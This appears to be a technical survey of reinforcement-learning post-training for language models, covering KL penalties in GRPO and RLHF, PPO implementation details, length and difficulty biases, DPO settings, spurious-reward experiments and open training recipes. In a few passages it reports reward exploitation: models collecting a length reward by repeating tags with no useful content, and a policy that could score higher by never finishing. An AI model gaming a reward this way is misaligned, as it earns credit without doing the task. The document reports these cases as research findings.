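Prime-RL, a library for asynchronous training, seems to have removed its KL loss. A single library can run with different KL estimators and placements, so knowing which library produced a published result is not enough to identify the gradient. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends recording the estimator and placement for every run.

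PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for TorchRL's K3 function, warns that the KL estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. For tokens from any other source, including an older policy, the function still returns nonnegative values, but their average is no longer the KL divergence in either direction.

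## Training reasoning models without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models avoid estimating the KL penalty by setting β to zero. The formula for π* divides the reward by β, so it no longer defines an optimum when β is zero. The objective also no longer includes the starting model. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, regardless of how many different solutions it produces.

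### Why developers dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, accepts that RLHF should keep a model near the reference model it started from. It argues that this restriction is unnecessary when a model learns to write long chains of reasoning, because the model moves far from the reference anyway. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward, does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

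Neither the DAPO paper nor Liu and colleagues measured the effect of removing the KL penalty. The DAPO recipe raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 percent with plain GRPO to 50 percent, but the paper's breakdown of that gain omits the penalty's removal. Liu and colleagues set β = 0 in every experiment, so they had no runs with a penalty for comparison. StepFun's *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports stable training without a penalty and suggests that a penalty could limit exploration. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the penalty held back test performance in multi-stage training.

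The derivation itself gives little reason to expect such a restriction. Let A be the reference model's success rate on a problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the optimal policy's success rate is

A e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A e^(1/β) )

With β = 0.04, the optimal policy's accuracy is at least one-half if the reference model solves the problem at least once in 72 billion attempts. Perfect accuracy requires a KL divergence of only −log A, where A is the reference model's accuracy. For a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts, that is 6.9 nats for the whole response, regardless of its length. So if a small penalty slows learning, the cause is probably the training process or the limits of the network, not the optimum that the penalty defines.

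The same formula weakens the claim in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) that the reverse KL confines the policy to responses the reference model can already produce. Like the example by Xu and colleagues, this claim depends on reference probabilities of exactly zero.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes images and text, with GRPO on about 20,000 questions. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems with images.

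| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with a constant penalty | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty that depends on difficulty | 66.1% | 40.1% |

Removing the constant penalty raised the MathVista score by 3.6 points. Of the four question categories that Hong and colleagues list, three changed by less than a point, while statistical reasoning rose from 69.4 to 78.1 percent.

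Accuracy rose quickly and later declined without the penalty, but rose more slowly and kept rising with it. The 66.1 percent in the table is the highest point of its run, so the 64.1 percent is probably also a peak and would not reflect the decline. The model trained with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks than the one trained without it. Hong and colleagues attribute both the decline and the weaker general results to forgetting.

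Their own method weakens the penalty for correct answers to hard questions. If a share d of the attempts at a question fail, it multiplies β for the correct ones by

1 − exp( e(d − 1) )

where e is about 2.718. With eight attempts, the factor is 0.91 if seven are correct and 0.29 if only one is. This did better than either a constant penalty or none, so at least in this experiment the trouble was where the penalty applied, not that it existed.

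Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty (β = 0), but a small penalty (β = 0.0001) was enough to prevent this. They infer this from the curve of the format reward, which a response earns for using the required tags, and say the result may be specific to this kind of task.

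It is surprising that such a small coefficient helped, possibly because Liao and colleagues used K3 in the loss, and its gradient can be huge for a token that the policy has almost stopped producing. They also trained a small set of added weights with learning rates of 5e-6 to 1e-5, whereas the DAPO recipe uses 1e-6. They did not test whether a lower rate would also have prevented the collapse.

The same experiments show that rewards computed by a program can have errors. Liao and colleagues added a reward for length to discourage empty reasoning, but some responses received it for repeating the tags with nothing useful between them.

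A stronger penalty can lower accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) introduces a method that trains on varied prompt templates and compares it with GRPO at β = 0.04 over a long run. The penalty delayed the collapse of GRPO training, but accuracy stayed far below that of the new method. The comparison changes the prompts as well as the penalty, so it does not show how much the penalty itself lowered accuracy.

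*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength for the KL penalty differs by domain and that a weak penalty or none works well for mathematics, but it gives no figures. The model was trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in one stage. A reward model scored the general requests, so the original reason for the penalty still applied to that part of the data.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the conflicting reports. The penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, which preserves variety and helps the policy generalize when the starting model is capable, but mostly blocks learning when it is weak. This does not explain the collapse in the video experiment, where the smaller model started at only 23.3 percent on the benchmark and still needed a penalty, though a very small one.

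### Which correct answers survive

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer, C, a probability of 0.5. Without a KL penalty, always answering A, always answering B and any mixture of the two are equally good. A penalty favors whichever has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence is 0.92 for always answering A, 2.30 for always answering B, and lowest, at 0.69, for answering A 80% of the time and B 20%. Dymetman calls this mixture the filtered model, because it is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. He proves that the RLHF optimum approaches it as β, the weight of the penalty, goes to zero, so even a tiny penalty selects one policy from infinitely many.

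Without the KL penalty, the final policy depends on the path training takes, and policy gradients favor correct answers that are already common. If correct answers A and B start with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, a wrong answer has the remaining 0.5, and each answer has its own logit, a gradient step of size 2 raises A's logit by 0.4 but B's by only 0.1, because the policy samples A four times as often. The probabilities become about 0.59 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.30 for the wrong answer. Both correct answers become more likely, but the ratio of A to B rises from 4 to 5.4.

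*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes lost variety to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common answers are no longer reinforced more because they are already common. A KL penalty would then be needed only to keep the policy near the reference model.

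Dymetman warns that a small β can fail to preserve variety when the policy cannot represent the filtered model. His example uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot reliably copy the first. As β fell, the policy's success rate approached 100 percent, but its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

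Only part of that fall follows from the objective. A policy of this type can always be correct while producing three different sequences, one for each middle token, which allows an entropy of up to 1.1. Such a policy can also be closer to the reference model than any policy that always produces only one of them, and it then scores higher on the objective at every positive β. The restriction on the policy explains the loss of the other six correct sequences, but the further fall to almost a single sequence must have another cause, most likely that gradient ascent did not reach the optimum.

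### Does the reverse KL reduce variety?

Before RLVR, *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) suggested that the reverse KL itself could explain the uniform output of RLHF models, and it derived versions of DPO with other divergences. The usual argument is that the reverse KL lets a policy concentrate on one good region, or mode, while the forward KL penalizes it for no longer producing any response that the reference model produces. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this argument about reasoning models.

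GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy typically concentrates on a few responses, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL. In both cases, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between responses with equal rewards. If one correct solution is 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still 1,000 times as likely under the optimal policy. When rewards differ slightly, a weak reverse KL penalty concentrates the policy further. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148.

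"Collapse" here means an uneven spread over good solutions, not a loss of the starting model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the objective to aim for an even spread, and report that this improves diversity with either divergence.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the other kind of loss using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which can fall even as accuracy on a single attempt rises. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL database queries and tested it on Bird, which matches the training data; on Spider, a different set of queries; and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages six test sets, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions.

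| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.35% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.37% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.45% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 60.98% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.23% |

On Bird, the reverse KL preserved as much variety as the forward KL. Outside the training domain, it did no better on Spider than training without a penalty, and it did worse in mathematics. This conflicts with the experiment by Hong and colleagues, where the penalty helped on general benchmarks. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

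The rows also differ in more than the divergence. In the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs, Li and colleagues applied the divergence only to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and trained on the rest without a penalty. For the forward KL, they saved a correct response from the starting model and trained the policy to keep it likely, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. The advantage could come partly from this fine-tuning, or from leaving hard problems unconstrained, as in the method of Hong and colleagues.

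Li and colleagues also kept the division of problems fixed and tested a family of divergences between the reverse and forward KL. Across three settings progressively closer to the forward KL, accuracy on Spider with 16 attempts rose from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6 percent. The forward KL itself reached 85.7 percent. The choice of divergence therefore seems to matter, even though both directions preserve the same odds in theory. In practice, the policy does not reach the optimum, and the forward KL trains directly on responses that the policy may no longer sample.

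The benefit was smaller for a model that was already good at the task. Training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over seven test sets from 65.4 percent to 67.7 without a penalty, 68.0 with a reverse KL penalty and 70.4 with a forward KL penalty.

### Other limits on how far the policy moves

Without a KL penalty, clipping still limits each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The DAPO recipe raises the upper limit to 28 percent to give rare tokens more room, which increased entropy and the variety of samples. But the limits are reset relative to the latest policy with each batch, so clipping slows drift without bounding the total. A token that gained 20 percent in every batch would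 go from 0.01 to above 0.9 in 25 batches.

A small learning rate also slows the policy's movement away from the initial model without limiting how far it can eventually move. The reward can provide a stopping point, because GRPO's advantages are zero when every sampled answer to a problem is correct. That problem then contributes no gradient, although training on other problems can still change the policy's answers to it.

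Sampling from the current policy also helps. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning can shift responses the model already produces toward higher reward and leave its other behavior largely unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls probability toward outside examples. This may be why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting. The Skywork report found that on-policy training reduced the loss of entropy and improved test results. This protection is weaker when samples come from an older policy. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, asynchronous training without a penalty became unstable.

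DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a more selective limit. It ignored a response if its advantage was negative and its average log-probability per token had fallen by more than a set amount since sampling. Successful responses stayed in the batch however much the policy had changed.

A compromise is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty then limits sudden changes, while the total distance from the starting model can keep growing. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines such updates with a corrected KL gradient and a cap on the weights given to old samples. It reports up to 6 points higher accuracy than DAPO on AIME problems, though this gain can't be attributed to the moving reference alone.

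## Implementation details that change results

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), to features that appeared only in the code or as minor details in the PPO paper. The standard PPO code had nine such features, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, lowering the learning rate during training and using a special method to set the network's initial weights. Many researchers had credited PPO's success to clipping, its best-known part, which PPO uses in place of TRPO's explicit limit on the KL divergence between successive policies.

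Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots to move, using each algorithm with and without these additions. The table shows the average reward on three tasks.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
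| PPO with the additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 220 to 501 points. Without the additions, PPO led by at most 99 points and was slightly behind on Walker2d. TRPO with the additions beat standard PPO on Humanoid, but Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and used the standard ones for PPO.

Clipping also fails to keep probability ratios within the allowed range. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does not change the step. Clipping only removes the gradient of a token whose ratio has already left the range. How far the ratio overshoots depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. In these experiments, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

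### Details in an RLHF pipeline

The robot policies were small networks that started from random weights, so the same additions may matter less for language models. But RLHF has its own implementation details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's early system for summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 of these details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and reproduced OpenAI's finding that larger models gain more from RLHF. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

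A model stops writing by producing an end-of-sequence token. Training code adds padding tokens to the shorter responses in a batch and leaves the padding out of the loss. Many programs use the end-of-sequence token as padding, so they also leave the real end-of-sequence tokens out of the loss, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-sequence token, because training uses only the score at that position. For one summary, the score was 0.65 at the end but −4.87 at the first token. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-sequence token therefore has no valid score, and the code assigns it −1.

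Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores normally doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can when unfinished summaries receive a fixed penalty instead of a score from the model. If good summaries scored around −3, for example, a policy could get a higher reward by never finishing. Huang and colleagues avoid this by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero.

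Some PPO implementations initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model. PPO computes advantages by subtracting the value network's predictions from the rewards, so a value network with a randomly initialized output would at first produce nearly arbitrary advantages, which would push the policy in random directions.

An optional normalization step called reward whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. It subtracts the average reward in a batch, divides by the standard deviation and adds the average back. One possible reason for the effect is that whitening can introduce a length penalty that the original reward didn't have. For example, if a 30-token summary has a reward of 3 at its last token and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. Whitening then turns each zero into about −0.09, so every extra token lowers the total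 reward.

### How much of PPO can be removed

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that much of PPO is unnecessary for language models because pretraining and fine-tuning already concentrate the probability on a few good tokens. In the paper's RLHF runs, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. The policy also earned more reward when the advantages relied less on the value network's predictions and more on the rewards actually received.

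They then removed the value network and treated the whole response as one action, which leaves REINFORCE with a simple baseline. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the others. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to those in the dataset, and the average response length in the last setting.

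| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama | Tokens per response, HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

The simpler methods did better than PPO in all three settings. But PPO's Llama responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong. Judges also tend to favor longer answers. For both reasons, the 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO in that setting probably overstates the benefit of simplification. The gap on summaries, about 10 points, is stronger evidence that simplification helps.

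### The length and difficulty biases in GRPO

GRPO also drops the value network, but it adds two divisions that the policy gradient doesn't contain. It divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation s and averages the loss over each response's tokens, which divides by the length |y|. A sampled response then contributes

( R(y) − b ) / ( s |y| ) × ∇ log π(y)

where b is the group's average reward. If b and s are treated as constants, the average of this expression is the gradient of the expected value of (R(y) − b)/(s|y|). GRPO therefore trains the policy as if this quantity were the reward.

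If we set b to 0.25 and ignore s for now, a wrong answer with 100 tokens has an effective reward of −0.0025, while one with 1,000 tokens has −0.00025. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. Correct answers of the same lengths have effective rewards of 0.0075 and 0.00075, so training favors shorter ones. In ordinary REINFORCE, the baseline b doesn't affect the expected gradient, but here it determines how strongly training favors long wrong answers and short correct ones.

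*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found, as expected, that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. But the length bias does not explain every difference between training on correct responses and training on incorrect ones, since *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends after removing the bias.

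The other division changes how much each problem counts. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)). For large groups, GRPO's gradient for the problem is therefore

∇p / √( p(1 − p) ) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

so GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Division by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient by 2 at p = 0.5 and by about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

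*What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as giving very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than prompts with even odds. That is true only of the rarer outcome. At a success rate of p = 0.01, a success has an advantage of about 9.9 but a failure only −0.1, so the average absolute advantage is 0.2, compared with 1 at even odds. GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than the plain policy gradient does, but not necessarily more weight than it gives other prompts.

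Extra weight on hard problems may be desirable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own parameter. With GRPO, 17 percent of the gradient came from problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the average success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 0.99. The simulation leaves out interference between problems, so it can't show whether a real model would benefit.

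Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It uses R(y) − b as the advantage and divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length. If one response in a group of four succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and the others have −0.25. RLOO would give 1 and −1/3, which are the same values multiplied by 4/3, so the two methods have the same gradient up to a constant factor.

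When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, responses initially grew longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Accuracy was about the same. Longer responses during training are therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more carefully. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, this comparison does not measure their effects separately, but only the division by length directly rewards longer wrong answers.

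The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* no longer divides by the standard deviation but still divides by length.

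### When generation and training software disagree

Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they carry out the arithmetic differently. The responses are then off-policy before the first update.

Small changes in how a program runs a model can change the model's output. Huang and colleagues found that moving the padding from one side of the text to the other changed their largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005. They consider this negligible, but errors in token probabilities can add up over a long response. If two programs' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token response differ by a factor of e^10, or about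 22,000.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem within one program. Two passes over the same response give different probabilities, so PPO's ratio no longer starts at 1 and the KL estimate becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues disable dropout.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes two larger sources of disagreement. The first arises in mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference between generation and training can change which experts the model selects, and training then updates different parameters from the ones that produced the token. DeepSeek records the experts selected during generation and reuses those selections during training. It reports that this was crucial for stable training and has used the method since DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier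 model.

The second source is top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens during generation. Suppose the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.45 under the full model is then sampled with probability 0.5, so its ratio is 0.9 before any update. For a response of 100 such tokens, the ratio would be about 0.00003. DeepSeek applies the same exclusions during training, so both programs compute probabilities over the same tokens.

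If the training program recomputes the old probabilities itself, PPO's ratio starts at 1 and doesn't show the mismatch between the training program's probabilities and the generation software's. DeepSeek uses the probabilities reported by the generation software to decide which unsuccessful responses to ignore, so its test reflects both this mismatch and any changes to the policy since the responses were generated.

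### Settings in DPO

DPO avoids most of these problems because it doesn't generate responses, but its settings interact. If training widens the difference h between the two log-ratios to 10 on a typical pair, the weighting factor in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.48 for β = 0.01, 0.27 for β = 0.1 and 0.007 for β = 0.5. With the smallest β, the factor barely shrinks, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. This may be why DPO's win rate fell so sharply with more passes over the data in the experiments by Pipano and colleagues, which used β = 0.01.

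Using the same learning rate for two methods can favor one of them. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and explicit reward models with the same learning rate, batch size and order of examples. DPO's implicit rewards were less accurate on validation data at all three model sizes. They suggest this is partly because a reward model can change its score through its final linear layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With their β of 0.05, a reward margin of 1 requires a shift of 20 nats in the log-probability ratio between the two responses. Lin and colleagues, who used other datasets and separate settings for each kind of model, found almost no gap on in-distribution data.

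Some variants of DPO divide each log-probability by the response's length. For 200-token responses, β must then be 200 times as large to have the same effect. The division also changes w_c/w_r, the ratio of the gradient weights on the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, to |y_r|/|y_c|. If the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, its log-probability gets half the weight, which makes likelihood displacement more likely.

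The reference model also matters. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues with Llama 3 models, HyPO lost nearly half of its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval without its stronger reference model and fixed margin, so the loss does not account for the whole lead.

### Random rewards that improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that even the reward can matter less than expected. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard test set. The table shows the gain after 300 steps.

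| Response earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. A random reward is independent of the response, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Something other than the reward must have improved the Qwen model.

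A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping. While a token's probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, random rewards push it up and down equally on average. Above 1.2, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, which bring the ratio back. Below 0.8, the reverse happens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping can therefore push such a token up but never down, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

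One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason by writing Python code, which it can't run. Shao and colleagues found code in 65 percent of its answers before training and in about 90 percent or more afterward. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. If these two accuracies had stayed the same, an increase to 90 percent would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 points, so most of the 21.4-point gain must have another source.

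*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The spurious rewards also had much less effect on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Scores there changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

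Contamination could explain what the model knew, but not how random rewards brought it out, so it doesn't rule out the clipping explanation. Other results suggest that memorized problems don't fully explain the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem, even though there was no problem to remember. *Checking the Checkers* also reports evidence that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some non-Qwen models improve too, and it leaves the question open.

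Much of the gain from training with random rewards may come from undoing the effect of an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 percent of MATH-500 with Qwen's own prompt template but 69.0 percent with no template. The second score is close to the 70.8 percent that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Experimenters comparing two algorithms should use the same starting model, training data, prompt template and reward for both. They should also normalize the loss, end responses and place the KL penalty in the same way, unless they are testing one of these choices. If a new method comes with additional features, they can test the old method with those features too, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

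Comparisons between methods should equalize tuning effort, computation and the number of sampled responses. Settings such as β and the learning rate need not match, because a value that suits one method can handicap another. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model shows whether one method performed better merely because it moved further from that model.

Each method also needs several runs. Huang and colleagues trained every model size with four random seeds, and two of their 1-billion-parameter PPO runs over-optimized so badly that GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Either run alone would have made PPO look ineffective. Checkpoints should be chosen by the same rule for both methods, without using the test results.

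The original model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no additional training. For claims about a new reward, a run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward. Shao and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment on models outside the Qwen family.

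## Open post-training recipes and the choices theory does not settle

Developers of a language model must choose a loss, preference data and an order of training stages, and theory often doesn't settle these choices. A few teams publish their recipes with ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe and measure the effect. Readers can then see which choices the team based on measurements and which it adopted from earlier work.

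### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

Hugging Face's Zephyr (2023) was an early success for DPO in an open chat model. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored several models' responses to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

Meta's developers trained Llama 3 (2024) in several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, collecting new comparisons of their latest models' responses along the way. They added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, which helps keep chosen responses from losing probability. They also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the loss, because the model otherwise tended to repeat itself or stop abruptly. They suspected that the loss was trying to raise and lower the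 probability of these tokens at once, since they appear in both the chosen and rejected responses. At each stage, they averaged the weights of models from different runs.

Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Its DPO loss divides each response's log-probability by its length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made the preference data. Strong models, some with about 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response. This procedure is based on the assumption that a model needs to see responses better than its own.

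### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues question that assumption. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a preference pair can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

The first experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The model had learned a direction of change and carried it far past the examples. The DPO derivation allows this but does not predict it, because the comparisons contained no responses with 81 headings.

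The main experiment started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned model. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had a small model write the chosen responses and a smaller one write the rejected ones. They used no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
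| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The small models were weak on average but not on every benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 percent on MATH, twice the starting model's 31.2, so some of the improvement could be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K is a cleaner test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored lower than the starting model there, 66.2 percent to 76.0. DPO on the smaller model's responses still raised the starting model's score to 79.8.

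Another experiment compared DPO directly with supervised fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but rose slightly to 64.5 after DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

With 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Two datasets made the model worse than before DPO. In these, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop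 is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

### A theory of the difference

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. The student and its two teachers are vectors θ_0, θ_c and θ_r, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one, θ*. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the worse teacher's. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

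θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The better teacher points more nearly toward θ*, so this difference has a component toward θ* even if both teachers are worse than the student. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the three vectors' angles with θ*, and let e_0, e_c and e_r be the parts of the unit vectors perpendicular to θ*, which represent errors. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 ⟨e_0, e_c − e_r⟩

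The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is positive when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a high-dimensional space, random errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually small.

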